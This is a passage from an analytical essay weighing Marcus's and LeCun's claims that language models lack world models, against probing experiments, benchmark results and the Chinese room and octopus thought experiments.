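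Alexander put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. A five-year-old isn't missing any part of the brain that adults use for such questions, so her mistakes don't show that she lacks the ability to model the world. Adults make similar mistakes when they are dreaming or not concentrating. Alexander once dreamt that his bride didn't turn up at their wedding and that he married a friend instead to avoid disappointing the guests, which made perfect sense to him at the time.

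He also cites interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he had not seen. This is weaker evidence than the child's answers, because the man may have followed the reasoning but declined to vouch for a stranger's premises.

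One child and a short list of questions prove very little about language models, but Alexander's point needs only one case of a learner who makes such mistakes and later outgrows them. He thought scaling had a nearly even chance of producing a world model, and objected mainly to Marcus's confidence. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and did better, and Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem that no later version would ever solve.

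Marcus responds to comparisons with people in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, an article for Communications of the ACM. He writes that he isn't interested in a general intelligence that can't do arithmetic. He wants machines that combine the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the power of digital computers. That goal is reasonable, but it is a higher standard than the one Alexander was discussing. A system could fall short of it and still understand the world as well as people do.

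### LeCun's argument

According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. In his 2025 essay, Marcus discusses a similar definition from a DeepMind paper. He suspects that a function of this kind won't be enough for general intelligence, because he wants a record of particular things and their properties.

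LeCun's argument has three premises:

1. To act intelligently, a system has to predict where its possible actions would lead and choose between them.
2. Text leaves out most of the knowledge this requires, which people and animals acquire by watching and acting.
3. Predicting every detail works for text but not for video and other signals from the physical world.

LeCun concludes that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and that a machine that does will have to learn to predict in a more abstract form. This conclusion doesn't depend on his separate argument that errors build up from token to token.

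The first premise is plausible, but a language model can also predict consequences by describing them. If asked what will happen when somebody pushes a glass off a table, it will give a sensible answer. LeCun said at Brown that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. That can't be true of outcomes that are easy to describe, so the question is how accurate such predictions are in unfamiliar physical situations. An agent that writes software can often manage without accurate predictions, because it can run the program, read the error message and try again, but a robot carrying a tray of glasses needs them because it can't undo a drop.

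### A child's eyes and the world's text

LeCun supports the second premise by comparing quantities of data. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said that the internet has roughly 10^14 bytes of public text and that about as much data reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). He assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, so the child takes in about 1.7 million bytes a second. A person would need half a million years to read the text that developers use to train a large language model.

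LeCun's figure is about right for a training set, since Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens come to 6 × 10^13 bytes at four bytes each. It is too low for all public text, which would be about 2 × 10^15 bytes by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate. But a factor of 20 makes little difference to LeCun's point that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as a large language model and understands far more about objects than any text could easily convey.

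But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. By this count, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 6 billion bytes, far more than any encyclopedia article contains, and learns almost nothing. LeCun accepts that vision is repetitive and considers this an advantage, because a learner needs regularities to predict. He may well be right, but then we can't use the number of bytes to judge which source teaches more. Children born blind receive no visual data and still grow up to understand the physical world through touch, hearing and what people tell them.

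IBM also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, building up the necessary concepts along the way. He has seen nothing like this in current deep learning. His remark also counts against LeCun's comparison, since a cat takes in an enormous amount of visual data and never arrives at electromagnetism. A student can learn it in months from a textbook of a few million bytes, because text can contain conclusions that took people thousands of years to reach.

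The second premise is therefore convincing for skills such as pouring coffee, but much less so for physics or law. It also applies only to models that learn from text alone. Many of today's models also train on pictures and sound, and developers could add as much video as a child sees. LeCun needs his third premise to explain why that wouldn't be enough.

### Why predicting every pixel is wasteful

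A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video, because even a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers.

Suppose that a network outputs a single predicted frame instead, and that training penalises the squared error of each pixel. A white ball on a black floor is about to roll left or right, with equal probability. Take a pixel that will be white (1) if the ball goes left and black (0) if it goes right. If the network predicts the value *p*, the expected penalty is

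½(1 − p)² + ½p²

which is smallest when p = ½. The network does best by predicting a grey smudge on both sides, although this will certainly be wrong.

Current video generators avoid blurry predictions by picking one possible future and drawing it. LeCun objects that they make up plausible details to do so, and he said in Paris that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world." A robot crossing a park has to detect whether the path is clear, and a network that uses its capacity to predict the movement of every leaf has less left for the path.

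LeCun's reasons don't support a claim that strong. A network that wastes some of its capacity may still learn what matters if it has enough left, and generating a convincing video of a falling cup requires some grasp of how cups fall. Many generators also predict a compressed version of the video instead of raw pixels, although that version must keep enough detail to reconstruct the picture. Marcus offers better evidence that something is missing. In a generated video of a chess game, one player reaches across the board and slides the opponent's pawn sideways over several squares. The scene looks real, but the move is illegal. The example shows that a generated video can look realistic and still be wrong, but it doesn't show that generators can never learn to avoid such errors.

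### How JEPA predicts and plans

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed it as the centre of a system that would learn the way animals do. To train one on video, developers cut a recording into an earlier part *x* and a later part *y*:

- One network, an encoder, turns *x* into a list of numbers, s_x. Another encoder turns *y* into s_y.
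- A third network, the predictor, estimates s_y from s_x.
- Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and s_y.

Since the model doesn't have to redraw *y*, the encoders can keep the position of a car and drop the movement of the leaves behind it. But if the encoders turned every video into the same list of numbers, every prediction would be perfect but useless. Developers therefore have to add something to the training to prevent this collapse, such as a penalty if the numbers hardly vary from one video to the next.

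Even when a model predicts abstract representations, more than one future may be possible. A car approaching a fork may go either way, so LeCun gives the predictor an additional input, *z*, and different values of *z* lead to different predictions. This matters because things that are hard to predict can be important. Whether a pedestrian will step into the road is much harder to predict than the position of the kerb, and matters much more to a driver. An encoder that kept only what was easy to predict might discard information about the pedestrian.

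For planning, the predictor also receives an action. From the current state s_0 and a proposed series of actions, it predicts the states s_1, s_2 and so on, and another part of the system gives each state a cost, such as the distance from a goal. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

C(s_1) + C(s_2) + … + C(s_T)

then carries out the first of them, observes what happened and plans again. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are already about 10 million plans to compare. If the actions are quantities such as a steering angle, the planner can avoid trying them all. It calculates how a small change in each action would affect the total cost and improves the plan little by little, much as training improves a network's parameters. For longer plans LeCun proposes a stack of predictors, in which the upper ones look further ahead in less detail. A traveller decides to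 fly to Paris before deciding how to get to the airport, and never plans individual muscle movements.

A language model can do something similar by writing out several plans and comparing them, but it has to learn to do this, whereas in LeCun's design the search is built in. The 2022 paper was a research proposal and didn't describe a working system. LeCun told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that the paper was like giving the basic principles of rockets without the details of how to build one.

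LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to co-found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune, aims to build systems that understand physics and have persistent memory. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), with Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors. Its intended customers include power plants and drug manufacturers. LeCun says that V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in videos. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea will work. It is also too early to conclude from JEPA's modest results that the idea has failed, because Anthropic spent almost ten times AMI's funding on computing in a single quarter of 2026.

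### Symbols or learned representations

| | Marcus | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| What a world model is | A record of particular things and their current properties | A system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action |
| Where it should come from | Symbols and rules, joined to neural networks | Networks that learn from video and other signals |
| Main evidence that language models lack one | Illegal chess moves and invented facts | Machines that can't match a child or a cat in the physical world |
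| An example of the remedy | Stockfish | V-JEPA |

Marcus's complaint that nobody can point to the facts inside a language model applies equally to a JEPA, which stores what it has learned as unlabelled numbers. If a JEPA system learned to run a household, Marcus would be wrong about the need for symbols, even if the result confirmed LeCun's view that text isn't enough. Success for hybrids like Stockfish would give LeCun's view little support, because people write the world models in those systems by hand.

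### Does a language model with tools still count?

A language model that uses a chess program has access to a world model in Marcus's sense, because the program stores the board. As with Lean, Marcus can count the combination as the kind of hybrid he recommends. His claim about bare networks then doesn't apply to most of the products people use, because they have tools.

The harder case for Marcus is a language model that writes the tool itself. A coding agent can write a short program that stores a chess position, updates it after each move and lists the legal replies. This is an explicit, updatable record written entirely by the language model, which is difficult to reconcile with Marcus's statement that language models "never induce proper worlds of anything". He could reply that the agent was copying chess programs from its training text, and it probably was. A tester could check by inventing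 a new board game, giving the agent only the rules, and seeing whether its program keeps track of the game correctly.

LeCun's definition raises the same question. When an agent tries out its actions in a physics simulator, the simulator predicts the next state, so by this definition the agent and simulator together have a world model. LeCun can hardly object that the simulator is a separate part, because his own design also has separate parts. He could object that somebody has to write the simulator, and that no simulator covers everything that happens in an ordinary kitchen.

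### "Never", "not by text alone" or "not efficiently"

Marcus mostly writes about current models. In his November 2026 post on the Riemann hypothesis, he argues that "current" AI is not trustworthy enough for many applications, and that a general intelligence would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he says language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns", which is a claim about efficiency. His explanation goes further, because it implies that statistical learning without symbols will keep failing to produce robust world models. He thinks adding pictures wouldn't help, since image and video generators make the same kind of mistake. His position is therefore better summarized as a claim about the limits of neural networks alone than about the limits of text alone.

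Marcus doesn't name a result in the 2025 essay that would change his mind, though he comes close. He calls learning the rules of chess "table stakes" for general intelligence, so if a language model on its own never made an illegal move, he would lose his best example but wouldn't be proved wrong. He also quotes a test from Peter Voss, one of the people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence". Voss would put an AI with a general college education into a few randomly chosen remote jobs and see whether it learned each one as well as a person does, with no more time or help. A language model that passed would leave Marcus very little to defend, unless it used symbolic tools, which he could credit for the result.

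Robo Rhythms' *Yann LeCun Raised $1B Saying the AI Industry Got It Wrong* quotes LeCun as saying in November 2025 that the path to superintelligence through language models is "just never going to work". His reasons support weaker claims. The comparison with a child's vision is a reason to think that text alone isn't enough, and the argument about pixels is a reason to think that generating every detail is inefficient. The study that he and Randall Balestriero posted in October 2026 is also about efficiency. They report that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) on the French news site Numerama.

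The proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't change LeCun's mind. When Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had clearly arrived, LeCun answered sarcastically that he had only just learned of it, and that there were still no Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere and in all conditions. The Telugu news site Andhrajyothy (2026) reports that he added that a 17-year-old learns to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) also reports his remark that an AI that can't drive is a strange sort of superintelligence.

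This is a fair reply to Musk, because superintelligence usually means outdoing people at almost everything. It is weaker as an argument about language models. Most self-driving cars don't run on a language model, so the lack of Level 5 cars doesn't show that language models have failed. Driverless taxis work in limited areas (Level 4), using software that predicts how the surrounding traffic will move. They therefore have a narrow world model in LeCun's sense, but they still haven't reached Level 5. The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has also had 17 years of seeing and moving, as LeCun's own theory emphasises.

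LeCun can accept the proof without contradicting himself, because mathematics consists of sequences of symbols, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he had granted in July that language models handle such sequences well. But his first premise was that intelligent action requires predicting where each step will lead. Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts that was useful only for what it made possible much later in the proof. Either Claude foresaw some of this, and a language model can learn to predict consequences in mathematics, or planning of this kind needs less foresight than LeCun assumes. He could restrict the premise to the physical world, where an agent can't read the current state from a text, but then it wouldn't support a claim about intelligence in general.

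Neither Brown University nor French Tech Journal reports a condition under which LeCun would give up his view. The tasks he often returns to would make good tests if he also said which systems his claim covers. A language model trained on text, pictures and video that learned to drive a car anywhere after 20 hours of practice would refute both his "never" and his claim about efficiency, but if it needed 20 million hours, it would refute only the "never". At Brown in April 2026, he said of his own approach that within five years, at the very best, people might be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

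## Tests of whether language models contain world models

Marcus and LeCun both infer that language models lack a world model from tasks that language models do badly. Other researchers have looked for the world model itself by searching the numbers inside a network, checking whether all of a network's answers fit one possible world, and calculating what an agent must have learned to reach a wide range of goals. Their results don't always agree, partly because the term "world model" is used so loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict the effects of actions, and that even a set of rules for acting can count as containing a world model.

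### Reading the board inside a network

The Othello result that Marcus accepts as an exception comes from Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained an 8-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters on 20 million random but legal games. Each game was a list of squares, and nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a board. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can therefore change owner many times, and the list of moves doesn't show who owns it.

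The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games, because a second network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training a probe, a small second network that takes the numbers in one layer of the original network and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares. They also tried probes on a network with random weights, because a powerful enough probe might compute the board by itself. Those probes misclassified about a quarter of the squares.

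A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal numbers until the probe indicated a different colour on one square, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Measured against the legal moves on that board, the new predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The edits worked just as well on positions that can't arise in any legal game.

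Probes can miss things too. Li and colleagues had first tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums, and these were wrong about at least 20% of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a linear probe to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black discs from white. It was right about 99.6% of the squares. The model did have a simple record of the board, which the earlier linear probes missed because they were trained to find colours. This weakens Marcus's argument that nobody can point to the place where a language model stores its facts.

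The main objection is that the network may hold a collection of local rules and no real model of the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found "bags of heuristics" in the Othello network. One such rule might be that if the last move was at A4 and certain neighbouring squares are full, then B4 has changed colour. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal. But editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both local rules and a model of the board.

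The objection would be weak if the rules covered every case, since an ordinary Othello program also updates its board by looking along lines of squares. The best way to find out whether the rules leave gaps is to test the network in unusual situations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven other language models that had learned the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, but Othello is a simple world with 64 squares and one kind of event.

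### Does the behaviour fit one map?

Counting how often a model's moves are legal is a poor way to find gaps in its world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

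Two stricter checks compare the continuations a network allows after two series of moves. If both series lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after each. If they lead to different positions, the sets of allowed continuations should differ.

The main experiment in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One network, with 89 million parameters, was trained on shortest routes, and another, with 1.5 billion, on random walks. For pairs of start and destination absent from the training data, both networks gave valid routes about 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify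 the current intersection from either network's activations more than 90% of the time.

Both networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. But on the check that compares two ways of reaching the same place, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the second network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting drawing was much closer to Manhattan.

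They then forced detours on the networks by sometimes replacing the next direction with a random legal one. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of directions | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 directions. With a 1% chance of a detour at each direction, roughly a third of such routes would include a detour. Roughly a third failed, so a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make the network fail. Marcus describes this kind of brittleness.

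The network in the bottom row is harder for him to explain, because it was also a transformer that learned only by predicting the next direction. Its size doesn't explain its success, since a third network, just as large, learned from routes that were close to the shortest and failed almost completely when the researchers replaced 10% of the directions. Random walks include wrong turns and roundabout routes, which probably taught the network how to continue after a wrong turn, though it also had more data. The result also shows that a strict test of coherence can mislead. The network trained on random walks failed half of the check for matching positions and drew an absurd map, but it coped with detours at half of its turns.

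Vafa and colleagues found a similar mismatch in much larger language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues determined the answer. But it scored only 0.21 on recognizing that two sets of clues allow the same further clues when they leave the same seating arrangements possible.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In 2025 a team that included several of the same researchers asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned why they move. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

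Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further to output this force, on the theory that a network that already used Newton's law would need only a few examples. It did badly. They then searched for the formula that best described its answers on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, three of which left out the distance altogether. When they gave the true masses and positions to a simple statistical method, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

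The test may be unfair because a light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a network can't infer the mass, or the size of the force, from the orbit alone. The researchers therefore included the force at two points of each test orbit in the training data. A deeper problem is that predicting orbits doesn't require forces. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that had learned Kepler's account would fail a test for Newton's. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only check for a world model that the tester specifies in advance.

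Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment had divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the network had no information about which tokens represented neighbouring positions, and its internal map of space was still distorted after training. Liu's team gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

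To get from Kepler to Newton, they limited how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. The last two positions are enough, provided the network can work out a. With a long history available, it could extend the curve instead. With only the recent past, it developed an internal representation of the force.

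The 2025 failure was therefore one of learning under a particular training setup, and it doesn't show a limit of transformers. But the people who chose the changes knew which law they hoped to find. As with long multiplication, the experiment doesn't show that a network would find the right representation unaided.

The 2025 study also included a small test of three language models in public use, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with an unnamed "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The outcomes were the forces, and most of the answers were poor. All three models could have recited Newton's law, so they lacked the ability to recognise that it applied. Their successors may do better, and the test covered only five solar systems, too few to say much about the models in general.

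### What an agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that an agent with certain abilities must have a world model, whatever its internal structure. They define the model much as LeCun does, as the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state. An agent has such a model if someone could work out these probabilities from its choices, even if it doesn't store them as a list.

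Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. A tester asks it to press one of two buttons and then try the door 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. A competent robot presses the right button when *r* is 50 and the left when *r* is 90, switching at about 70. The tester can therefore learn how often the door opens just by watching which button the robot presses, so that information must have been in the robot's way of choosing.

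A real agent makes mistakes, especially when both goals are about equally hard, and this blurs the switching point. Let δ be the agent's maximum shortfall, so that its chance of reaching any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *n* be the greatest number of subgoals it can handle in sequence. Then the tester's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

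With δ at 10% and *n* at 101, the estimate for the door is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. With *n* at 10,001, it is within 0.7 points. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. A second theorem shows that an agent that cares only about its next step needs no model.

The proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the full state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents whose choices are partly random, however, the estimate is less precise and δ has to be below one half. In a simulation with 20 states, Richens and colleagues also recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

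The theorem supports LeCun's premise that intelligent action requires prediction. But it also means that if he accepts that a language model has this range of abilities, he must accept that it has a world model in his sense. Marcus can accept the abilities and still deny that it has a world model in his own sense, because recovering the probabilities doesn't show that there is a stable record of particular things. The theorem also doesn't prove that the agent uses its world model to plan. And if the agent is a language model with tools, part of the world model may be in the tools.

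### Unfamiliar games and a simulated robot

No benchmark checks the exact condition in the theorem, which requires success at many different goals in one world. The closest well-known test is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities the test requires. The score is based on how many actions a player takes, including exploratory ones, compared with a human baseline. Both unfinished games and wasted moves lower the score, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that the player finished 70% of the games.

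When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

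These scores are strong evidence that systems built on language models can learn how an unfamiliar small world works and act on that knowledge, which counts against Marcus's second premise. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores shows how much depends on the system around the network, so the higher score shouldn't be credited to the network alone. A player can also finish a level while knowing only the rules needed to reach the exit, which is less than the theorem requires. Asking the model to reach several new goals in a game it had just finished would be a better test of whether it had learned the other rules.

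LeCun's doubts are mainly about the physical world. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published in November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. How much the language model contributes to such a success depends on how it is connected to the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. The controller then supplies the knowledge of how to stay upright, and the language model decides where to go and what to pick up. *Robot-Use Agents* points to another weakness, the long delay between commands while the model computes the next one.

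A language model can therefore predict the results of actions well enough to direct a body through some tasks. This is evidence against the claim that it has no usable grasp of the physical world, but it failed in 39 of 100 attempts in a simulator, which is far below what LeCun expects of a child.

### A small text model that resembles image models

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compare what networks learn from text with what other networks learn from pictures. They start from an earlier observation that language models and image models represent things more similarly as they grow. They trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters on text alone, using pairs of captions that describe the same scene. Training makes the two captions' representations more similar, so the network keeps what the captions share and discards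 differences in wording.

The similarity measure uses about a thousand items, each with a picture and a text. For each item, it compares the ten most similar items according to the text model with the ten most similar according to an image model, Meta's DINOv2, and counts how many are on both lists. The JEPA scored 0.184, or just under two out of ten. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154, and none of the other language models scored higher than the JEPA. Chance would give about 0.01.

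Trained on the same collection of texts, the JEPA needed 21.6 million samples to reach a similarity that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, about 42 times as many. This is good evidence that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to learn this kind of structure. The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because training the JEPA requires information about which captions describe the same scene, which next-token prediction doesn't receive.

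The same figures are also evidence against the impossibility claim. Next-token prediction eventually reached the level the JEPA had reached earlier, and Qwen2.5-72B, with far more parameters and text, went well beyond it. Balestriero and LeCun have a theoretical reason to expect the match with images to remain imperfect: a language model uses part of its representation for things no picture contains, such as the choice of words. But a system that writes needs to represent the choice of words, so this isn't a defect in a language model. DINOv2 is also an imperfect standard, because it learned from different crops of the same photograph, which are poor pairs by the paper's own definition.

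The experiment also doesn't test for a world model as LeCun defines it. Its JEPA isn't given actions and doesn't predict their consequences, and according to the paper, the theory doesn't cover JEPAs that do. A network could correctly group pictures of glasses and tables and still be unable to predict what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table.

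## Arguments that language models cannot understand, whatever they do

A critic can accept that language models track Othello boards, work out unfamiliar games and prove theorems, and still deny that they understand anything. Some arguments for this view are compatible with any success, so no test could count against them. Others also predict that machines will fail at something.

### The Chinese room

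In *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but readers can tell that he didn't, and the program could give the same answer.

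Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

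According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was not persuaded by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980), he distinguished the man from the process the man carries out in his head. The man doesn't understand Chinese, he argued, but the process may, if it meets certain other conditions for understanding. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) agrees that the system could understand even if the man doesn't, but credits Searle with setting a real task for anyone who thinks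 it does, which is to explain how it can when the part handling the symbols doesn't.

Searle's argument depends on it being obvious that the man's work produces no understanding. But a man doing one operation a second would need about 4,400 years to produce one token of a 70-billion-parameter model's answer, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a process like that. This weakens the argument but doesn't show that the system understands.

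*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the rule book in Searle's Chinese room must contain a method of multiplying. Someone outside could ask, in Chinese, for the product of any two numbers, and a finite book can't list every answer. A man who follows the method is multiplying, whether he knows it or not. Searle could accept this, since he says that an adding machine adds but understands "exactly nothing".

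Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't rule out any observation or set any limit on what a language model can do, because he assumes that the room's answers are perfect. It is a thesis about what understanding consists of, which people have to judge by argument. It applies to every computer program but not to every machine. Searle thought that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think.

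### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a claim specifically about language models, by which they mean systems trained only to predict strings of text. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that somebody can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, which is not part of the text.

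In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't help.

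The octopus story supports both the thesis that meaning cannot be learned from any amount of form alone and the prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Searle made no such prediction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) drops the prediction by supposing that the islanders might never notice the octopus, which leaves only the thesis about meaning.

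### What happened to the predictions

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM."

The claim about arithmetic was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. That May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which could do three-digit arithmetic and had learned only by predicting text. GPT-2 Small, which has about a seventh as many parameters as the version they tested, later learned long multiplication, also from text alone.

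Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that a learner that prefers simple rules can settle on addition, even though infinitely many rules fit any finite list of sums. Similarly, a short method can cover infinitely many cases, as the rule for multiplication does. This answers Bender and Koller's main reason for expecting the octopus to fail, which was that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

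The predictions about the bear and the catapult are harder to judge. Today's chat assistants give usable advice on both, but they were trained on a great deal of text about bears and had further training after pretraining. The octopus had only two people's messages, and nobody has tested a model trained on so little. A person who had never heard of bears would do badly too. If the prediction depends on how little the octopus had read, it doesn't apply to language models. But Bender and Koller say that the amount of text doesn't matter, and if the prediction is meant to hold for any amount of text, the assistants' usable advice is evidence against it.

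They also proposed two tests that they admit are unfair. One is to train a model on Java programs without any examples of inputs and outputs, then ask it to run a program. They concede that real code collections include unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these. They count this as partial grounding, meaning a connection to something outside the text, and say that developers would have to equip the learner to interpret the tests. But to a language model a unit test is more text, and models learn from it without special equipment. Web pages similarly pair questions with answers and experiments with results. If such text counts as grounding, real language models never learned from form alone, and the thesis doesn't apply to them.

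In the second test, a system receives text and photographs with no link between them and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto an image model's representations accurately enough to find the matching visual concept. A model trained on text therefore learns some of the same structure as a model trained on pictures. But if the researchers fit the mapping using known pairs of words and pictures, they supply the link that Bender and Koller left out.

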